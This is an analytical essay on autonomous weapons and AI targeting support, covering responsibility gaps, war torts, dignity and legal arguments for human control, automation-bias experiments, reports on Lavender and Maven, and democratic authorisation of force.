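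Prosecutors cannot easily use the doctrine of command responsibility instead. It makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed out that a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit the underlying crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) similarly concludes that commanders and programmers whose actions helped to cause an attack are not criminally liable without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

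Crootof would leave this gap in criminal law open. She thinks that convicting people for the unpredictable acts of machines would punish the morally innocent and weaken a body of law that took nearly seventy years to build. She proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state would have to pay compensation whether or not any individual is guilty. Domestic law treats other dangerous but useful activities this way.

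She wants strict liability for autonomous weapons so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, which would often be impossible when a complex program has behaved in a way that even its designers cannot reconstruct. Paying for every unlawful result would also give a state a financial reason to ask whether it should use the weapon so often, which it lacks if it pays only for careless attacks. The state's responsibility is not controversial, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that the UN's work on these weapons clearly reaffirms it.

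Crootof's main example had humans in the loop. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, mislabelled an Iranian airliner as an F-14 fighter. The crew had data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat but authorised the system to fire, and all 290 people on board died. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy publicly punished nobody. So human approval does not guarantee that anyone is held to account, and a state may pay for a death without accepting blame.

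Such payments are hard to compel. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and when Crootof wrote, just 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. The United States, Russia, China and France had not. She suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue for victims, but the states that use these weapons would have to agree to it. War torts would also meet only part of Sparrow's demand. They would compensate relatives and give governments a reason to be careful, but they would not identify a person who decided that someone should die.

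### A life that someone has considered

Suppose that an autonomous weapon never makes a mistake. Sparrow's question about whom to try for its war crimes then loses much of its force, as two of the authors of Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, have argued elsewhere. Many people would still object to a machine that hunts and kills human beings. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued in 2012 and 2013 that a person should not die without another human being having considered whether to take that life. The argument can run as follows:

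1. Even in war, we must treat our enemies as persons.
2. To kill someone while treating them as a person, a moral agent must consider them and judge that there is sufficient reason to kill them.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a human target, no moral agent makes this judgment about the person who dies.
4. So it is wrong to kill people with such weapons, however accurate they are.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) bases a version of this argument on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel thought that hostile acts must be aimed at a person "as a subject", which rules out attacking civilians to put pressure on their government. For Sparrow, asking whether someone is a combatant already acknowledges their humanity, because it allows that they may have a right not to be attacked, but nobody asks this question when an autonomous weapon selects the target.

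Artillery is the main problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a wood where enemy troops are hiding does not consider them individually, and a missile crew may be hundreds of miles from the barracks it destroys. If these weapons are acceptable, premise 2 seems too strong. Mines are a less useful comparison for its critics, because people who accept the argument can also condemn anti-personnel mines. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that nobody who uses these mines takes responsibility for who dies, and many governments have banned them by treaty since 1997.

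Sparrow sees a weakness in the third premise, which treats the robot as the killer. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool with which its commander kills, like a shell. Skerker and colleagues add that a robot that *was* a full moral agent could itself consider the target, so the attack would not lack that consideration. Sparrow falls back on what using such weapons expresses. He argues that what we express in our treatment of enemies matters even if convention partly determines which acts are disrespectful, and that this is enough to support a ban.

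But conventions change. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to self-service checkouts, and point out that only someone nostalgic for chivalry now thinks artillery dishonourable. They may be wrong about how people will react to robots that kill, but an argument from convention holds only as long as the convention does. Skerker and colleagues also doubt that autonomous weapons belong with poison gas and napalm, which are cruel to their victims, since a bullet from a robot causes no more suffering than one from a soldier.

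Skerker and colleagues then try to explain why a robot might wrong a soldier when a shell does not. They start from the view that soldiers who follow the rules may kill enemy soldiers, whichever side is in the right. On this view, people who join the armed forces give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. This "martial contract" is possible only between moral agents, who can understand the value of a life and decide to hold back. A machine cannot do this, so soldiers cannot have given it permission to target them.

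The commander cannot pass on their own permission either. A client who lets an accountant see her tax records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and a businessman cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. According to Skerker and colleagues, using artillery breaks no contract because the gunner does the targeting, not the gun.

This explains the difference between the weapons only if the machine does the targeting. Wood denies that it does, because the machine executes a process that a human has set. An officer who shells the woods picks a place. An officer who sends a munition there to attack armoured vehicles picks a place and a type of object, and it is hard to see how that shows the crews less respect. A defender of the martial contract can answer that the first officer has judged that enemy soldiers are there now, while the second may not know whom the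 munition will find. That difference is small if the munition searches only those woods for ten minutes, but large if it can roam a province for a week.

The contract also assumes that soldiers on both sides are equals, which many philosophers reject. Skerker and colleagues do not try to prove this assumption. They want to explain why people recoil from these weapons, and they take no position on whether that concern should outweigh the lives a weapon might save. One of the three authors does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

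Human approval can fail the dignity test as well. An officer who mistook the Minab school for a military compound cannot have weighed the lives of the children inside. If dignity requires someone to actually consider the people an attack may kill, many attacks with a human in the loop don't meet that requirement.

### Judgments nobody can write down in advance

The legal argument concerns what the human contributes to the decision:

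1. An attack must satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality.
2. Whether it does depends on its context, which nobody can fully specify beforehand.
3. A machine cannot assess that context adequately.
4. So a human must assess it for each attack.

Sparrow gives many examples of why context matters. A weapon must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, but even a person with a rifle may not be a fighter, since in some countries men carry guns as a matter of honour. A decommissioned tank may stand in a playground. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, can look like one lying in ambush. A crippled warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat can also look like a working one.

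Proportionality is harder still, because the number of civilian deaths an attacker may knowingly risk depends on what the attack would achieve, what else could achieve it, and whether the chance will come again. Judging these things requires knowing how the wider battle is going and how the enemy is likely to react. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued more generally that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a code for a machine to follow. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this view and Sparrow's responsibility argument.

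Sparrow argues that programming a weapon to consult a human in difficult cases would not remove the need to trust its judgment, because recognising a difficult case takes the same kind of judgment as resolving it. If we do not trust the machine to decide whether an attack is proportionate, we cannot trust it to identify the cases that a human should decide.

Sparrow did not think this ruled out autonomous weapons everywhere. There are few civilians under the sea, and combat aircraft, air defences and tanks are much easier to recognise than insurgents. A commander may also be able to mark out an area and a period in which destroying any military object would be justified. In that case, the commander makes the proportionality judgment before launch, and the machine only has to recognise a tank. He still saw a problem with enemy forces too badly damaged or wounded to fight.

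Sparrow argued in 2016 that a computer would need something like human-level general intelligence to judge context in cities and counterinsurgency. That argument supports the third premise much less now than it did then. General-purpose language models can reason about situations that no programmer described, and Maven already uses one to draft legal justifications for strikes. A well-drafted justification may still support a bad decision, but whether machines judge context adequately now has to be settled by testing rather than by philosophical argument from first principles.

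### Would a more accurate machine be enough?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines should only have to do better than soldiers. Soldiers get frightened and angry, and they shoot early because they want to survive. A robot can have better sensors, combine information faster and take more risks before it fires. Arkin concludes that we should prefer robots if they kill fewer civilians.

Sparrow answers that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. We can demand full compliance from soldiers because each of them could comply, even if few armies achieve it. In his view, Arkin's argument works only if the total number of deaths is all that matters.

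The example of the negligent soldier does not quite fit, because an officer who uses a well-tested weapon with a known error rate may be neither negligent nor aiming at civilians. The law of war requires feasible precautions, which can fail. The case for accuracy can also rest on individual risk rather than total harm. Under Simpson and Müller's test, *each* civilian must face less risk, so a commander may not endanger one village to save more people in another.

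Sparrow has a better objection to the claim that civilians would prefer robots. They may well prefer them to badly trained 19-year-olds with guns, but he compares this to consent under threat. The same objection applies to Simpson and Müller's baseline, *r*₁, although they do not rely on actual consent, because *r*₁ is the risk from an army that the attacking state has chosen to send. If the war is unjust, a government deserves little credit for making it somewhat less dangerous. The comparison also leaves out wars that would not happen if they put soldiers' lives at risk, an objection that Simpson and Müller themselves call serious.

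Accuracy is also easier to measure for distinction than for proportionality. Investigators can often establish afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank. No equivalent fact settles whether six expected deaths were excessive for an attack on one radar, so testers could only compare the machine's answers with those of experienced commanders, who disagree with one another. A machine that matches their answers may still lack the ability to disobey, which Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky value in soldiers.

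Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as is feasible. Where accuracy can be measured, a state must therefore compare the machine alone with the same machine when a competent person checks its targets, not just with an unaided soldier. If the check saves civilians, their test requires it, even when the machine alone is better than a human alone. If people mostly approve the machine's choices without real scrutiny, or overrule it when it is right, the test gives no reason to keep the check.

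### Which arguments need a human at each attack

Only the dignity argument requires a human to take part in each attack however well machines perform, and only when the targets are people. Under the martial contract, a moral agent has to do the targeting. This requirement would forbid a munition that searches a city for armed men, even if it never made a mistake. It hardly applies to a weapon that shoots down missiles or destroys an uncrewed radar. If the radar truck has a crew, the argument allows the attack only if the officer's choice of area, hour and vehicle type counts as targeting them.

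The responsibility argument requires less human control. If a weapon does not learn in the field and stays within narrow limits, a competent officer who sets those limits before launch can be responsible for the result. Sparrow's argument would require a ban, or a human involved in each attack, only for machines that choose targets in a much stronger sense than these weapons do. Crootof's proposal for war torts does not require a human to be involved in the attack, since the state pays either way.

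The legal argument for human control depends on what current machines can do and where they are used. Limits set before an attack may be enough at sea or in an evacuated stretch of desert. In a crowded city, a person should assess each attack as long as people still notice things that machines miss.

Better machines can therefore weaken one argument for human control while strengthening another. A weapon that can understand a crowded street weakens the legal case for keeping a human involved in each attack. But if it does so by forming its own view of what to attack and why, it also more closely resembles Sparrow's robot aircraft, and the officer who launched it has a better excuse for what it does.

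## Whether approving a target amounts to controlling it

The arguments for human control hold only if the person who approves an attack has made a judgment about it. An officer who confirms whatever the software proposes is still formally responsible, but has not considered the people the attack may kill or applied the law to the case. The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because they are wrongly presumed to preserve human judgment.

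On 16 September 2026, witnesses raised the problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm.

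### How approval becomes routine

The software determines what the officer sees. It sorts images, intercepted calls and old records, then presents a list of targets with a summary of each. The officer can reject a target but cannot weigh evidence the software does not show.

The officer also has little time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Many of those 2,000 would have had some chance to notice a mistake. The remaining staff could spend the time they save on checking, but armies buy this software largely to strike sooner.

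Rejecting a target is harder than approving one. Approval may take one click, but an officer who rejects a target has to find contrary evidence, explain the decision and hold up everyone else. If the target later kills friendly soldiers, the officer will have to explain why they overruled the system. People generally blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, which should make officers more willing to hold fire. But an army can reverse that incentive by judging a targeting team on how many targets it produces. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) blame such incentives and institutions more than the technology.

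Finally, most recommendations are right, so checking usually finds no error, and each uneventful check makes the next one seem less necessary. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

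### What the experiments found

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

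People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer could have been sensible, since the advice was often right and participants got only about half of the practice rounds right, no better than chance.

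*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

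Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Participants who reversed their answers had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it.

Results from military samples are more mixed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly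 twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one that wasn't (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them.

The difference may not be due to military training. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets also knew more about AI and got 77% of answers right during practice, compared with 52% for the public, although the estimates adjust for AI background and practice scores.

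Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The count probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The strongest evidence against automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might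 die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says they found no automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on a single study. The comparison measures how readily people approve strikes, and someone who distrusts software in general can still fail to notice that a particular recommendation is wrong.

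Software may sometimes have little effect on people's decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated battlefield scenarios in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labels objects on a screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted what they saw.

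A machine may influence people on moral questions about as much as a colleague does. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, about half of each group changed their choice (20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again.

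In a medical experiment, experience only partly protected professionals from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

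### What this means for trained officers

These results may differ partly because some participants could check the answer more easily than others. The cadets had a picture and a guide, and the Australian participants trusted what they could see, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of an image. The radiologists fit this pattern less well, since they had the mammogram in front of them. But reading a mammogram takes judgment, and a confident suggestion can make an expert doubt a correct first impression. Deciding from a man's phone calls whether he is a fighter seems closer to reading a mammogram than to comparing the shape of a wing with a guide.

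Experiments can show that automation bias exists and which conditions strengthen it, but they can't measure how often a working targeting team approves a bad target. Participants in these studies had no commander waiting, hadn't slept badly for a week or lost friends to the enemy, and didn't approve thousands of good recommendations before meeting a bad one. A real officer may also have legal advisers, colleagues and live video to help find a mistake. Some of these differences cause laboratory results to overstate the risk of approving a bad target, while others cause them to understate it.

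Most of the experiments also study one person and one piece of advice, whereas an army can build deference into its procedures. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the system's tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong and established practice favoured the automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice may be doing what its superiors taught it. In that case the cause lies with the senior officers who set the practice, as Kahn and colleagues say of procedures that demand too much trust in AI.

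Teaching crews to distrust their machines isn't a safe remedy either. In Crootof's account of the Vincennes, the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If they are right, the people on board died because of algorithm aversion.

### Lavender and Gospel

The main evidence that officers approve targets without real scrutiny comes from Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based his reporting on conversations with current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. According to *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted on Schneier on Security, the Lavender system identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the campaign, and many operators reportedly came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.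 Küsters and Conradie cite reports that the Gospel system proposed far more sites to bomb than human analysts could, including the homes of junior operatives.

The army says these systems only help gather intelligence. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE that defends the army's practice, under army procedures staff use AI only early in the targeting process. Others then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. Only a commander may decide to use force, and must start from the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted messages.

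Both accounts could be partly true, since one describes what operators say they did and the other describes what the procedures require. Figures on how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would help settle the matter, but the article doesn't give any.

Kahn and colleagues offer a third explanation. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made a similar point at the September hearing. If commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, he said, the machine operates within a framework that humans set.

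If this explanation is right, the commanders who set the acceptable risk had the most control over the attacks, and an officer could follow every rule and still approve many bad targets. Spending longer on each file would then help only if the officer could apply a stricter standard than the commanders' own.

The Minab strike is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem. Only anonymous officials have described Maven's part in it, and even if their account is accurate, it doesn't show that an officer deferred to Maven. The officer might have checked the site against the intelligence database and found that they matched, because Maven had used the same outdated record.

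### An illusion of legitimacy

Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that human approval can make an attack look more legitimate than it is. Her essay *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) responds to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. She thinks that line has ethical value but suggests, wrongly, that a human's authorisation is the main safeguard. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

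1. People accept attacks as legitimate partly because they believe soldiers take due care to spare civilians.
2. Due care requires someone to judge the target in its particular context.
3. Software that produces target profiles selects the features it finds relevant and removes much of that context.
4. An officer who sees only the profile therefore cannot make this judgment.
5. So the officer's approval creates an impression of due care without the care itself.

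In the terms used earlier, approval gives the attack perceived legitimacy without making it morally legitimate.

An incident described at the September hearing shows what a profile can miss. In Kirkuk in 2004, two young men fired a machine gun from a car near an American patrol. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An accurate report that two men were firing a machine gun near a patrol could have got them killed.

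Villar objects to systems that turn information into a target ready for attack, but not to software that only displays the information and lets an officer decide what it means. Her third and fourth steps therefore depend on how an army designs and uses its system. Officers who open the original images and messages, as the Israeli procedures require, can recover some of the context, but probably not if they have only 20 seconds.

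She also describes the turn to decision-support systems as an attempt to win public acceptance for controversial weapons. She offers little evidence about armies' motives, and they have other obvious reasons to want these systems, including speed. But the appearance of care can mislead the public even if no one intended it to.

### When software also interprets the evidence

Newer systems could take over more of the work that comes before approval. An AI agent combines a language model with tools and a memory to plan a task, carry it out and adjust the plan along the way. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent selects which sensors to rely on and may send a drone for another look. It detects that three cameras picked up a colour matching the hostage's clothing,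 and determines when it has enough evidence to answer.

Older targeting software follows goals and thresholds that people set beforehand. An AI agent can interpret an order, divide it into smaller goals and choose when to consult a human. It can also interpret new evidence differently based on data stored from earlier missions. Davidovic argues that this moves interpretation and initiative from people to the machine.

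She proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must form a real part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the main reason the suspect is wrongly charged is the police officer's omission. Similarly, a military officer may sign off on a strike when the agent's choice of evidence explains most of the result.

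One reply is that commanders have always depended on other people's summaries. Ekelhof reported an estimate that intelligence staff do most of the work of targeting. But a commander can question an analyst, who made a human judgment and can answer for it. In the prosecutor example, we know whom to blame. If an AI agent left out the crucial evidence, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible, which is the responsibility gap Sparrow described.

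Another reply is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, much as Wood would rely on limits that people set before launch. But Wood required that a weapon not learn in the field, and these agents adapt to what they remember. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise an agent as it works. It makes too many choices too quickly, so they would need another AI to watch it, and would then be judging that AI's reports.

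Her argument is weaker if the officer has separate evidence. An officer who watches live video of the truck and sees children climbing in has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the agent's summary. Final approval therefore fails the test mainly when the agent controls nearly everything the officer knows.

It isn't clear how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, is built around such an agent. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Language models may also make people less likely to doubt mistakes. Küsters and Conradie point out that the models present even false conclusions in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test, however, of whether this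 strengthens automation bias.

### An illustration: 1,000 recommendations

The number of wrong targets approved depends on how many errors the reviewers detect. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. That rate is an assumption, though Küsters and Conradie quote a similar estimate for Gaza by the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey. If reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, they wrongly approve 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − *d*) targets. The last column assumes they approve all 900 correct recommendations.

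| Errors detected | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

All five teams have a human in the loop. Officers would approve about 55 wrong targets if they did as well as the very experienced radiologists did when the AI was wrong, and about eight if they did as well as the West Point cadets. Neither figure is a forecast, because the tasks are so different.

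The number of wrong targets approved also depends on how many recommendations the team reviews. If the software produced 10,000 recommendations with the same error rate, a team that caught 95% of the errors would still approve 50 wrong targets, as many as a team that caught half of the errors in 1,000 recommendations.

A faster system can also increase destruction without making any mistakes. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than the law allowed because they could not find or strike them all. He and Yuval Shany fear that software will remove this restraint. They suggest stricter limits on civilian harm when software helps choose the targets. A more careful approving officer would not solve this problem,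 because every target could be lawful.

### Making approval mean more

The most direct remedy is a minimum review time. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran war, in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. An army would have to add reviewers or strike fewer targets, so commanders may resist a minimum. Reviewers could also wait out the required time without examining the target. To make people think, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having them consider the case before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook's own participants gave a first answer before the robot spoke and still deferred to it.

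Independent evidence addresses the problem more directly. If one reviewer catches 50 of the 100 errors in the illustration and a second reviewer with separate sources catches half of the rest, 25 remain. If the second reviewer consults the same outdated database as the first, nearly all of the other 50 may remain. At Minab, a recent satellite image was better evidence than a second look at the old record. A bill in Congress would require a source other than AI to confirm targets. Such a rule would need to exclude human reports that only repeat the software's data.

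More explanation does not always help operators. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that armies should avoid systems whose reasoning nobody can question, and should give operators the authority to override the systems they use. But Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In *Black Box Warfare*, extra information made people as willing to approve strikes based on software as strikes based on human intelligence, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify that trust.

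Training seems to help, though researchers have not shown which kind works. The cadets' results are encouraging, and another study's title reports that warning people about the risk of AI error reduces how much of an AI's bias they acquire. A warning alone may not be enough, since Holbrook's robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Mysyshyn wants armies to test their systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them. An army could also measure its officers' detection rate by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many they catch.

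Audit records would show what happened in real attacks. To test whether approval amounted to control, the records would have to include what the officer saw, which sources they opened, how long they took and how often they refused. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that some AI systems may be hard to audit after the fact. He also called for specialised training for the people who use them.

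Armies would also have to compare these records with what their strikes hit. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to the wrongful targeting of civilians. An inspector general had already found that the military's work on civilian harm had lost staff and funding. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year, but does not have to say whether AI played a part. Klasing proposed adding that requirement.

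## What democratic authorisation and accountability require

An officer can take care over each attack and still be fighting a war that the government had no right to start, with a weapon that the public has never discussed. Supporters of democratic control argue that the officer's care cannot correct either problem.

### Four acts of democratic control

Democratic authorisation and accountability involve four separate acts:

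- Consent to the war: representatives vote on whether to use force, against whom and for what purpose.
- Consent to the class of weapon: they decide whether the armed forces may have and use weapons of a new kind, such as drones that choose their own targets.
- Public rules for its use: the government publishes who may use the weapon, against what and with how much human involvement.
- Scrutiny with sanctions: representatives find out what happened, make those in charge explain it, and can respond by cutting funds, forcing a resignation or referring a case to prosecutors.

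A state can perform one of these acts without the others. In 2001 the US Congress consented to a war when it authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. But for more than a decade the government kept most of its rules for drone strikes on suspected terrorists secret, so the public could not judge whether the strikes followed them.

Consent to a class of weapon is rarer. Legislatures usually pay for weapons through a defence budget in which a new targeting system may be one line among thousands, and members can vote for it without knowing that it exists. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that no national legislature has ever reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. The paper examines three cyber operations: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges; NotPetya, which spread from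 Ukraine to companies around the world; and Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure. Legal responsibility could be established in each case, but no domestic democratic review took place. Western governments attribute NotPetya to Russia and Volt Typhoon to China, and a parliamentary review in either country would have meant little. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is better evidence that democracies omit such reviews.

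The paper proposes that governments notify the legislature within 72 hours. That would help with scrutiny, but telling representatives about a decision is different from asking for their consent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) would require a legislative vote, rather than an executive order alone, before a state deploys an autonomous cyber weapon that may attack civilian types of target.

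Some governments publish rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions the US directive on autonomy in weapons and the Australian Defence Force's published policy settings for its own use of AI. Published rules give citizens a standard to hold officials to, but an executive can write or change them without a vote. The law of war also requires states to review each new weapon for legality before using it. Government lawyers usually do this in private, and they assess whether the weapon is lawful, not whether the public's representatives want it.

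After the Minab strike, American legislators struggled to get answers. In May Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). The Lantos commission heard from experts in September, but it cannot pass laws or cut funds. The Pentagon had still not released its own report by then.

The four acts also depend on one another. In the 38 days from the start of the Iran war to the ceasefire, US forces struck 13,000 targets. No committee could examine that many attacks one by one. Representatives can control force on that scale only if they settle the rules beforehand and then check samples and patterns. Without published rules, they have no agreed standard to check against.

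### From controlling weapons to controlling wars

In *Il/legal War* (Suchman 2025), a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Lucy Suchman argues that the debate about human control is too narrow. Suchman is an anthropologist who has studied AI and human-machine interaction for more than three decades. The chapter begins with the case against autonomous weapons that she presented to UN delegates in 2016.

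That case is a version of the legal argument for human control. She told the delegates that nobody can code the judgment needed to recognise a civilian, because the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Engineers can test whether software meets its specification, but not whether a real battle will match the conditions the specification assumes. She concluded that states should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

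Her later argument doesn't depend on what machines can do:

1. Meaningful human control, as campaigners use the phrase, concerns the use of weapons in military operations that are already under way.
2. Soldiers can therefore exercise it in a war that their government began illegally or on false grounds.
3. The belief that people can fight wars in a rational, controlled way also helps to make war seem legitimate.
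4. The people whose control matters include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted".
5. So meaningful human control should extend to democratic governance of the decision to go to war, and to institutions that can hold governments to account for it.

Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States wanted a UN Security Council resolution supporting the war. An official at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, asked its British counterpart, GCHQ, to help monitor UN delegates' private communications for anything that might give the United States an advantage. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the request, and the *Observer* published the story on 2 March. When a police officer reminded her that she worked for the British government, Gun answered that she worked for the British people.

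The Bush administration presented the UN with false evidence of weapons of mass destruction, and the invasion went ahead despite the leak and what Suchman calls the largest worldwide public opposition ever demonstrated. British prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the trial to challenge the war's legality.

If a well-informed officer had approved every missile fired at Baghdad, the invasion would have met the standard of human control, but its legality would have been just as doubtful. The example therefore supports the first two steps of the argument well.

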